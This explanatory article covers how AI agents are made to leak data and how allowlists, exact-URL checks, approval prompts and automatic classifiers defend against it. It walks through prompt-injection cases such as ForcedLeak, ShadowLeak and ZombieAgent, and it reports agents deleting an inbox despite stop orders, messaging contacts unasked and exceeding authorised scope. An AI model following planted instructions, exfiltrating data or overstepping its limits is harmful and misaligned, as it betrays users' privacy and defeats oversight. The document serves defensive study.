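The proxy and the browser check each request's domain against the permitted list without reading the conversation. They therefore block requests to unlisted domains even if an attacker has manipulated the model into treating those requests as legitimate.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Along with routine steps, the prompt included one that sent the employee's cloud login keys to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for a conflict between the user's wishes and the agent's actions could not detect it, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have stopped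 the theft, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the keys out of the agent's reach.

The protection lasts only as long as the agent stays inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a command fails inside it, Claude can ask to run the command outside. Depending on the settings, the user or a second model decides whether to allow this. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs without approval. Administrators can remove this option so that failed commands can't be rerun outside the sandbox.

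A list also restricts only the traffic checked against it, so even a careful list can leave another route open for leaks. In Claude Code, the sandbox's domain list covers shell commands but not the separate web-fetching tool, which follows its own permission rules. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns of the same gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, where web search and web fetching bypass the network controls.

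### The "Silent Egress" experiment

Lan and colleagues' "Silent Egress" compared an allowlist with other defences against the same attack. The agent summarised web pages and ran on an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers varied where the planted instruction appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all.

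The agent leaked data in 423 runs, or 88.1% (the paper's summary rounds this up to 89%), and its answer usually showed no sign of the leak. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent sent nothing to the attacker's address, so the planted text caused the leaks.

Redirects made almost no difference. Asking for the secret in pieces lowered the success rate from about 99% to 77%, probably because the small model failed to follow the longer instructions. Splitting the secret also made the theft harder to detect, since a filter that looks for a complete password won't find one in any single request.

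The researchers then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
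| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of these together | 0% | 0% |

The stricter system prompt, which told the model to obey only the user and to treat web content as data, failed in two thirds of the runs. Markers alone made no difference, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model judges who is speaking largely by how the text sounds.

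With the allowlist, the agent tried to send the data in all 30 runs and failed every time. The planted text misled the model as often as it did with no defence, so the allowlist alone prevented the leaks.

The zeros for the filters are weaker evidence. The filter for suspicious addresses looked for certain words, and the researchers' own collection address contained one of them. The agent never made an attempt when the filter for random-looking text was in place. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such text because of the monitoring, but it is unclear how the monitoring could have had that effect, since the filter acts only after the model has written its request.

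The small model, the secrets in its context and its mostly minimal instructions favoured the attacker. The choice of domain favoured the allowlist, because the researchers deliberately gave the attacker one that no sensible company would permit. A working list blocks such a domain every time, so 30 runs would have been almost as informative as 3,000. The experiment shows that a list stops traffic to domains that are not on it, but not how often attackers will find a use for a permitted domain. The researchers also did not test leaks through name lookups.

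They also didn't measure how much the list reduced the agent's usefulness. The list had four entries, three of them servers belonging to an imaginary company. The agent still read the hostile page each time, so the list evidently didn't apply to the automatic preview that loaded the page. If it had, the agent could not have summarised most of the pages people ask about.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

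In four cases from 2025 and early 2026, data left through a domain that was on the list. Researchers demonstrated all four.

Noma Security reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Like SalesBleed a year later, the attack began with text planted in the public form where strangers leave their contact details. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, the agent collected the email addresses of other potential customers and wrote them into an image URL. The employee's browser then requested the image.

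Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked that request. But according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the policy still permitted a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired, which anyone could buy for as little as $5. Willison recounts in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* that Noma's researchers registered the domain and found the customer data in their own server's log. The flaw's severity score was 9.4 out of 10.

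The browser worked correctly, since the domain was on the list. Salesforce had trusted the domain because of who owned it, but the list recorded only its name. The domain therefore stayed on the list after its registration lapsed, when the reason for trusting it no longer applied.

SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reported that Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Salesforce did this by checking the agents' output against its Trusted URLs list, in addition to the browser's policy. This check later misread unusual addresses in SalesBleed. In a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Noma said the new controls would also help keep the trusted domains properly maintained. Much of that maintenance is easy to automate because a domain's expiry date is usually public.

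### Superhuman and the form service

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a test of Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. A user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, which included a message containing planted text. The user didn't have to open that message. The assistant put the contents of other emails into the web address of an image, and the user's browser requested the image.

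Superhuman's content security policy permitted docs.google.com, a reasonable domain for an email program to trust because people constantly share documents from it. But the domain also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a questionnaire and read the responses. Google Forms accepts responses through a web address, so the browser submitted the emails to the attacker's form when it tried to load the picture. One answer from the assistant could leak several complete emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, or parts of more than 40.

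PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features the following Monday and released a first fix the next day. More fixes followed, the last on 11 January 2026, after PromptArmor reported further findings.

Some of the other leaks that PromptArmor found in Superhuman's products did not need Google. The email assistant's web search could open any address, so it could send private data directly to an attacker's site. The content security policy could not prevent this because it applied only to what the browser loaded.

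Three months later, on 21 April 2026, PromptArmor reported to OpenAI that a hostile email could also make Codex send the full text of other emails to a Google Form by displaying a picture. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, according to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*. Superhuman's case had been public since January, and Willison had identified its cause the same day, so a company that builds an agent evidently can't assume its engineers have read about another company's mistake.

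### Claude Cowork and the API that accepts any account

Claude Cowork, a separate product from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, works on files in a folder that the user chooses. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one, and a proxy blocks most outside domains. One permitted domain is that of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude and which Cowork needs to function.

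In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor showed how files could leave by that route. The test user had connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a "skill" file with planted text that included an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork used the key to upload a loan estimate to that account, where the attacker could read its financial figures and partial social security numbers. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* notes that nobody had to approve any step. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a separate test with a different planted document also succeeded against Opus 4.5, which was then known for resisting injection better.

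The proxy checked only the request's destination. The request went to Anthropic, which the list allowed, but to a stranger's account there. Anyone reviewing a log of destinations would have seen a connection that Cowork makes all the time.

Anthropic knew about the weakness before Cowork existed. Rehberger had found it in the code-running feature of the Claude chatbot, whose default list was meant to permit little more than sites for downloading software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* says that Rehberger reported it on 25 October 2025 and that Anthropic closed the report within an hour, classifying it as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme for security flaws. Five days later, Anthropic said that this had been a mistake and that such leaks were in scope. The classification mattered because this flaw required a better proxy rather than the better training that a model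 safety problem requires.

Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic's eventual fix is similar. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now reads the traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so a request with an outsider's key fails. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Anthropic also says that the failure was in the proxy it had built itself, not in the widely used isolation software in its products.

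### Antigravity and the request log

Antigravity, Google's program for writing software with AI agents, can open pages in a browser and comes with a list of sites the browser may visit. In November 2025, PromptArmor discovered that the default list included Webhook.site, a service that gives anyone a web address and shows them every request sent to it. Programmers use such services to test whether their software sends the right messages.

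In the test, a user gave Antigravity a link to an online guide that contained planted text. The agent gathered pieces of the user's private code and login keys for an Amazon cloud account, then opened a Webhook.site address with this data in it. A setting should have kept the agent from reading the file with the keys, but it covered only one of the agent's ways of opening files, and the agent used another.

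A list of permitted domains normally protects against sites whose owners record stolen data. Here the list permitted a site designed to record requests and show them to whoever set up the address, so an attacker didn't need a server, a domain or an account on a larger service.

PromptArmor says it published *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* without first reporting the problem privately because Google had already acknowledged the risk of data theft. Antigravity warned new users about it, and Google's page for security researchers listed such leaks among known issues that it was working to fix, so it paid no rewards for reporting them. PromptArmor mentions no change to the default list of permitted domains. It argues that a warning is a poor substitute for such a change, because Antigravity encourages users to run several agents at once and check on them only occasionally.

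### The test that a domain must pass

The software compared the names correctly in all four cases, but the fault was in the lists' contents. Anthropic concluded more generally from Cowork that an entry on a list is a "capability grant" that permits every function available at that domain. For example, Superhuman's engineers wanted to display documents, but they also permitted form submissions.

A proxy controls only where data goes, so it can't stop outsiders from reading what the agent sends to a permitted domain. A new domain is therefore safe to add to the list if no outsider can read what the agent sends there.

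An outsider can read data sent to a permitted domain in several ways. They may own the domain, as in ForcedLeak, or have an account with a service that stores what it receives, as with Superhuman and Cowork. The site may also display its incoming requests, as Webhook.site does, or relay requests to other sites, as Microsoft's preview service did in EchoLeak.

The first of three domains that a company might want to permit is "payroll.company.example", an internal server that only staff can sign in to. It qualifies for the list if it has no public pages and doesn't fetch web addresses for its users. Even then, the company should consider who counts as an outsider. If every employee can read the notes that an agent attaches to a payroll record, the agent can leak one employee's salary to another without any data leaving the company.

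"Forecast.example" is a commercial weather service that receives the name of a town and returns a forecast. A thief who plants text in an email gains nothing by making the agent send secrets there, since only the weather company can read its logs. Permitting the domain is therefore safe against thieves, as long as it doesn't also host a public forum or customer accounts that can receive data. But an agent could still mistakenly send a list of patients along with the town, which would give the weather company data it has no right to.

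The code-sharing site github.com is clearly unsafe to permit, because anyone can open an account and a public project there. Anthropic and Docker both give it as their example of a domain that is too broad, yet programmers' agents need it so often that Docker's own sample lists include it. A company can instead keep copies of the code it uses on an internal server and permit only that server. It can also run a proxy that decrypts the traffic and refuses uploads to accounts other than its own, much as Anthropic did for its API. Most filtering proxies don't decrypt traffic, so they see only the name of the site, and Anthropic says a program can exploit this to reach hosts that aren't on the list.

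Content security policies can narrow the permission further. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* advises Salesforce's customers to avoid entries that cover many sites at once if users can post material on any of them. It also recommends blocking images from a permitted domain unless the page needs them. Under that rule, an assistant could still offer a link to a Google document, but the browser would not contact Google until the user clicked.

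One unsafe entry is enough for a leak, so long lists are risky even when each entry looks sound. If each domain on a list independently had a 2% chance of offering a function that outsiders can exploit, the chance of at least one unsafe domain would be about 10% for a list of five and about 64% for a list of 50. The true figures are unknown. Default lists deserve particular suspicion because a vendor writes them to suit every customer and most customers never read them.

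Willison called finding domains that can't leak data "a tricky proposition" in September 2025, before any of these four cases became public. Finding them is manageable for an agent that needs only a few internal servers. But an agent researching on the open web has to visit sites that nobody has checked, so a strict list would constantly stop it. OpenAI warns that the resulting false alarms can teach people to click through warnings without reading them, which is one reason it checks whole addresses instead of relying on a list of trusted sites.

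## How do rules about exact web addresses stop leaks?

A list of permitted domains allows every address on a site, including one with private data written into it. A stricter rule checks whether the exact address was already public before the agent started work. If it was, the agent can't have written the user's secrets into it. In the soup example, the address of the recipe page was already public last week, but the address containing the dentist appointment didn't exist until the assistant wrote it. Software that loads the first address and refuses the second stops the leak, even if both are on the same site.

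The software therefore needs a way to recognise an address that the model didn't make up. Anthropic's web fetch tool looks for the address in the conversation, while OpenAI's check looks for it in an index of the public web.

### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic released its web fetch tool for developers in September 2025. According to the documentation, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not construct addresses itself. When Claude asks for a page, the software applies these checks, though not necessarily in this order:

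1. It rejects any address longer than 250 characters.
2. It looks for the address in the conversation. The address must come from a user's message, from the result of a tool that runs on the developer's own systems, or from an earlier web search or web fetch.
3. It refuses an address that appears only in Claude's own text or in the output of code that Claude ran on Anthropic's servers. Without the second restriction, Claude could compose an address by writing a program that prints it.
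4. It applies the developer's domain list and limit on the number of fetches, if the developer has set them.

Willison tried the rule in the Claude app when it was new and found that Claude could not open addresses it had put together. But he also noticed a weakness in the second check. Many applications insert an outsider's text into the user's message, such as an email to be summarized. Every link in that email then counts as supplied by the user. People also paste in text others have sent them, as the employee did in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud login keys.

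Anthropic has since added an optional setting that makes the tool reject addresses found only in the results of the developer's own tools. This would block an address in an email that arrives through a mailbox connector, but not one in an email that the application has copied into the user's message.

The documentation warns that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. An assistant that reads both private mail and the open web meets neither condition, although such agents most need the protection.

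### OpenAI's public index

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. In January 2026, OpenAI described how ChatGPT uses the resulting index when it is about to load a page or an image automatically:

1. The software compares the exact address with the index.
2. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it.
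3. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. ChatGPT then opens the link only if the user chooses to.

Rehberger writes in Embrace the Red that ChatGPT also seems to treat an address as safe for the rest of a chat once the user has typed it there.

The two designs block different harmless pages and depend on different assumptions.

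| | Anthropic's web fetch tool | OpenAI's check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | Pages that Claude loads with this tool | Pages and images that ChatGPT loads automatically |
| Harmless addresses affected | Public pages whose address Claude knows but nobody has mentioned | New or private pages that the crawler hasn't seen |
| Main assumption | Outsiders' text in the conversation doesn't supply dangerous addresses | The index contains no addresses with users' private data in them |

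Suppose a newsletter contains a link with a number unique to each subscriber. If a mailbox connector returned the newsletter, Anthropic's tool can open the link, and the sender then learns that this subscriber's agent followed it. ChatGPT would stop before opening the link, because OpenAI's crawler would normally not have found it. ChatGPT would also stop before opening a link to a private document in a colleague's legitimate email.

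False alarms cause less trouble under Anthropic's rule. If a user asks for a well-known page without giving its address, Claude can search for it and open the search result. Under OpenAI's rule, there may be no public address to find, and the user has to deal with a warning. However, OpenAI's check also covers images.

### ShadowLeak

OpenAI's first check, from December 2023, covered pictures in ChatGPT's answers. In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that reads web pages and writes a report. Users could also connect it to their Gmail. The agent opened pages from OpenAI's servers, and the security company Radware found no comparable check on the addresses it could open.

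Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which a user asked an agent to research the day's email. A hostile message in the inbox led the agent to take an employee's name and home address from another message and send them to an outside server. The user saw no sign of this. The employer's network monitors would also have missed the request because it went out from OpenAI's network.

The model refused Radware's first attempts. Other restrictions blocked some requests, but inconsistently. The final version of the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. A fixed check on the address would have given the same result on every attempt.

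Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Afterwards, ChatGPT opened web addresses only in the exact form it had received them, without adding anything.

### ZombieAgent

By 26 September, Radware had found a way around the new rule against altering web addresses. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a hostile email supplied a set of complete addresses, and ChatGPT revealed private data through its choice of which ones to open. Because ChatGPT didn't alter any of them, the rule didn't stop the leak. The attack could reach mail, files and code in services connected to ChatGPT, as well as the user's chat history and stored memories.

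OpenAI fixed this on 16 December, almost 12 weeks after Radware's report. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026). Rehberger dates OpenAI's stronger, index-based check to around August 2025, a month before Radware's report. But the check probably didn't yet apply to links in emails, because Radware's specially made addresses are unlikely to have been in any index.

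ZombieAgent could also outlast a single conversation. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory feature in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected service afterward. A file that the user shared could plant a lasting instruction in memory, and ChatGPT would then leak data before answering each new message.

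The attack spread in a simpler way than the comparison with a worm suggests. ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's own server, not ChatGPT, sent the next round of hostile emails to them. The recipients would therefore have received mail from a stranger instead of from someone they knew. Blocking the leak would also have stopped the spread.

Pascal Geenens, a vice president at Radware, says in the company's press release about ZombieAgent (Radware, 2026) that attackers are "already exploiting" the lack of visibility into agents. The release gives no example, and its legal notice classes that sentence as a forward-looking statement. Radware also sells protection for AI agents. There is stronger evidence for the flaw itself, because Bugcrowd, which handles reports for OpenAI, reproduced it.

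Geenens also called guardrails of this kind "a quick fix" for a specific attack. That description fits the August rule, which stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses but still let it choose among them. The index is a broader defence because it restricts the available addresses no matter how an attacker words the instructions.

### Links found along the way

Claude had a similar weakness. The Claude app can remember facts from a user's earlier conversations and load web pages. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, recounts how Ayush Paul showed in July 2026 that a hostile website could extract some of these facts. The site obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

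The rule let Claude open links found in pages it had already fetched. A website's owner can put any links in its pages, so the links Claude opened could reveal private data one choice at a time. The site showed its planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the page to check it would have found nothing suspicious.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward. It then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages, a change that Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reports. This makes Claude less useful for browsing. For example, it can no longer go from a manual's table of contents to a chapter unless the chapter's address comes from a search or from the user.

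Developers' own applications may not have the same protection. A version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* that covers Claude Fable 5 still lists earlier fetch results among the permitted sources. That version may predate the change, or the change may apply only to the Claude app.

### How much can still leak

ZombieAgent and Paul's attack both relied on the agent's choices, and it is possible to calculate the most that such choices can reveal. Suppose an outsider controls n addresses that the agent may open, and can see which ones it opens. One fetch can distinguish between n possibilities. That amounts to log2(n) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A series of k fetches can take n^k different forms, so it conveys at most

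k × log2(n) bits.

If a rule allows 1,024 exact addresses, each fetch can convey at most 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. Ten fetches can convey at most 100 bits.

For comparison, suppose an agent could freely compose a 250-character address, with 200 characters left for data. With 64 possible symbols for each character, that address could hold 1,200 bits. A rule that reduces this to 10 bits per fetch makes it much harder to steal documents. At about five bits per character, a 2,000-character email would take roughly a thousand fetches, or fewer if the attacker could compress it.

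Short secrets take fewer fetches to leak. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or slightly less than 20 bits, so two fetches could be enough to leak it. A hundred bits can hold about 19 letters and digits, which is enough for many names or passwords. Some damaging facts are even shorter. One bit is enough to reveal whether an employee's mailbox contains a job offer from a competitor, and three bits are enough to reveal which of eight colleagues wrote to a journalist.

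The formula gives an upper limit, and real attacks may leak much less. The model has to translate the secret into the right choices, and it can make mistakes when the instructions are long. The small model in the "Silent Egress" experiment leaked less often when asked for a secret in pieces, though a stronger model would probably do this more reliably. The formula also leaves out anything the outsider could learn from the timing of the requests.

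### Would caching or blocking repeat visits help?

OpenAI's paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges that an agent can still leak data through its choice of indexed addresses. Embrace the Red suggests two further limits. The software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that repeat requests during that time don't reach the website, or it could forbid the agent to visit the same address twice in one session. With either limit, the outsider sees each address at most once, at least until the stored copy expires.

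Rehberger also notes that requests may arrive out of order, which makes a message harder to reconstruct. The effect of each limit follows from counting the possible series of fetches:

| Limit | Most that the choices can convey |
|---|---|
| 10 fetches among 1,024 addresses | 100 bits |
| The same, with no repeat visits | 99.9 bits |
| The same, with no repeat visits and the order lost | 78.1 bits |
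| 10 fetches among 32 addresses | 50 bits |
| The same, with no repeat visits | 47.7 bits |
| 2 fetches among 1,024 addresses | 20 bits |

Blocking repeats makes almost no difference when the outsider has many addresses and the agent makes only a few fetches, because few would be repeats anyway. It matters more in a long session with a small set of addresses. A hundred fetches among 32 addresses could convey 500 bits if repeats were allowed. Without repeats, the outsider runs out of addresses after 32 fetches, which limits the total to roughly 120 bits.

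An attacker can respond by publishing more pages and waiting for the crawler to find them. Rehberger points out that anyone with a large website or blog probably has enough indexed addresses already. Blocking repeats would therefore make an attack harder but not impossible.

Reducing the number of addresses also has a weak effect, because halving it removes only one bit per fetch. Reducing the number of fetches works better, because allowing two instead of ten cuts the capacity by 80%. But an agent may need to read 50 pages to research a question, and a limit of 50 fetches would still allow it to leak 500 bits if all 50 went to one attacker's pages.

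Anthropic's tool offers versions of both controls. It stores pages by default to save time, though developers can switch this off to get fresh content. Developers can also limit the number of fetches, but the documentation gives no default limit. Failed fetches count towards the limit, which is sensible because they can carry data too. The limit applies to each turn separately, so a limit of two allows 40 fetches over a 20-turn conversation, which could carry up to 400 bits.

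An instruction planted in memory makes this worse because it can continue the leak in later conversations. A limit on each session then slows the leak but doesn't cap the total amount of data that leaves.

### Leaks and harms outside the rules

An address check doesn't stop leaks through email, so a company that adds an email tool needs a separate control on messages. A browser agent can also type private data into a form on a page whose address was already public. OpenAI promises to prevent quiet leaks only "through the URL itself", and text in a form is usually sent separately from the address.

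The environment where an agent runs code also needs its own restrictions. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* describes a leak from ChatGPT's code environment. The attack began when the user sent a single malicious prompt, such as one copied from a website. After that, each new message in the chat could leak, along with text from uploaded files and ChatGPT's conclusions, such as a medical assessment. A check on the page-fetching tool could not have caught this because the data left by a different route.

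OpenAI states that its address check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. A page that has been public for years can contain false information, and its owner can plant an instruction in it at any time without changing the address. An agent that reads the page may then give the user bad advice or, if it has the tools, write to the user's contacts.

Radware demonstrated one such harm alongside ZombieAgent. Its researchers could make ChatGPT give the user misleading medical advice by altering the medical history stored in its memory. This harm doesn't require data to leave the system, so even a perfect check on outgoing addresses would not have prevented it.

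## When should an agent have to ask first, or lose a tool?

A check on web addresses works because the pages people want to read usually exist already. But a useful email is nearly always new text, and it often goes to someone the user has never written to. Developers can still limit what an agent may send, or have a person review each message before it goes out.

### Limits on sending

An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need to send any. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends giving such an assistant a tool that can only read mail, and signing it in to the mail service with read-only rights. The mail service then blocks sending, even if the tool has a forgotten "forward" function.

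An assistant that helps with replies can save them as drafts for the user to send, instead of sending them itself. A hijacked agent then can't forward mail or write to the user's contacts in the background, but the protection depends on the user reading each draft before sending it. Opening a draft can also leak data if the mail program loads external images, as happened with messages that Copilot Cowork sent to its own user.

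A fixed set of recipients suits an agent with a narrow job, such as sending timesheets to the payroll office, but a sales agent has to write to strangers. Nylas, a company that connects software to mailboxes, describes a compromise in its documentation in which ordinary code checks every recipient against a list and holds messages to new domains for a human reviewer. If the check breaks down, the code refuses to send. Nylas estimates that 5% to 10% of actions are risky enough to need a reviewer.

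A limit on the number of messages reduces the damage from an attack without preventing it. Atlas wrote to everyone in a WhatsApp contact list. A cap of five new messages an hour would have spared most of them and given the user time to notice. Such a cap does little against data theft, because a single message can hold a whole chat history.

The last option is to ask the user before each message. The dialog should show the recipient's full address, the whole text and any attachments, and the program should then send exactly that version. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in use consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or poorly informed user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user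 had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (some cases involved both).

An early version of Claude's Gmail connection could not create or change emails. In August 2026, 9to5Google reported that Claude could send, reply to and forward emails, asking for approval by default. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that Claude reads mail without asking but needs approval to write or delete it, and that users can change these defaults for each tool.

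### Why the program has to enforce approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Fortune (2026) reported that it started deleting her inbox and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. Yue, quoted by Willison, said that the same request had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's context and lost the instruction to wait.

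No attacker was involved. An instruction to ask first is only text in the model's context, so the software can drop it and the model can fail to follow it. Atlas also had such an instruction but sent its WhatsApp messages without asking.

When the program enforces approval, ordinary code holds the model's message until the user clicks to approve it. The code still holds the message if the model forgets the rule or believes a stranger's story. The approval dialog must also be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that operates a browser could click a confirmation button on a web page itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

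The program that runs an agent also needs to enforce a user's refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are built to look for another way to do a task when a user denies permission. If a user refuses to let an agent email a file, the program should stop the agent from posting that file in Slack.

### How carefully do people check?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, though some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety.

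Anthropic also ran a controlled test. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

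*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in real projects over months. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of these reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

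An email is easier to judge than a line of code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain words, including the recipient, data or amount involved.

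| How the group made decisions | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model approves some actions and passes on the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules that the participants wrote | 39.6% | 10.9 |

In the group that had to approve or reject every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels. Participants seem to have based their decisions more on whether an action looked useful or harmful than on whether anyone had asked for it.

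The standing rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The comparison has weaknesses, since nothing real was at stake and Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group with standing rules. Still, unlike an "ask" rule, a "never" rule doesn't depend on the user being attentive when a prompt appears.

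### The case for automatic review

Anthropic chose to take most of these decisions away from the user. On 7 August 2026, it announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from the following week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode later became the built-in default on every plan.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outsider, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the classifier blocked Claude's attempt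 to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the controlled test, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so adding their checks would have raised the total to just under 90%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

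Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all these attacks without help from auto mode's classifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provides better evidence for automatic review in general, because the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with a reviewing model. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research built attacks to find weak points in auto mode's classifier, which still missed 7% of the attacks after improvements.

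Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he objects that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any classifier could recognise a harmful download presented as a routine setup step. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

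In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent test of the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. When agents attempted actions that the user had no right to authorize, the checkers approved 54% of them in Claude Code (based on only 24 actions), 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's.

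The 143 out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' test looked ordinary, unlike the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Of these, 132 broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or the tools' output. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of those actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones.

If a user asks an agent to email the minutes to "everyone who needs them", a checker has to guess who that is, but even ordinary code can check the recipients if the user names three people.

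Automatic review has since spread to other kinds of work. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps. On its Gmail help page, Anthropic promises approval before each email only "outside Auto mode". A classifier will therefore probably be the only check on outgoing mail for many people who never change their settings.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests matching permissions to risk, so that some actions proceed freely, some need approval and some are forbidden. A mail agent could search the mailbox without asking, but would need approval before writing to a new recipient. It could never forward a password-reset message, even with approval. Users would see fewer prompts, and each would be more likely to deserve attention.

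### What each missing condition costs

A developer can also remove one of the three conditions for theft. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, sets a similar requirement for any unsupervised session, and Meta gives an example of each choice.

| What the session gives up | Meta's example | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | A mail assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers |
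| Private data and sensitive systems | A research agent uses a browser with no logged-in accounts | Help that draws on the user's mail, files or calendar |
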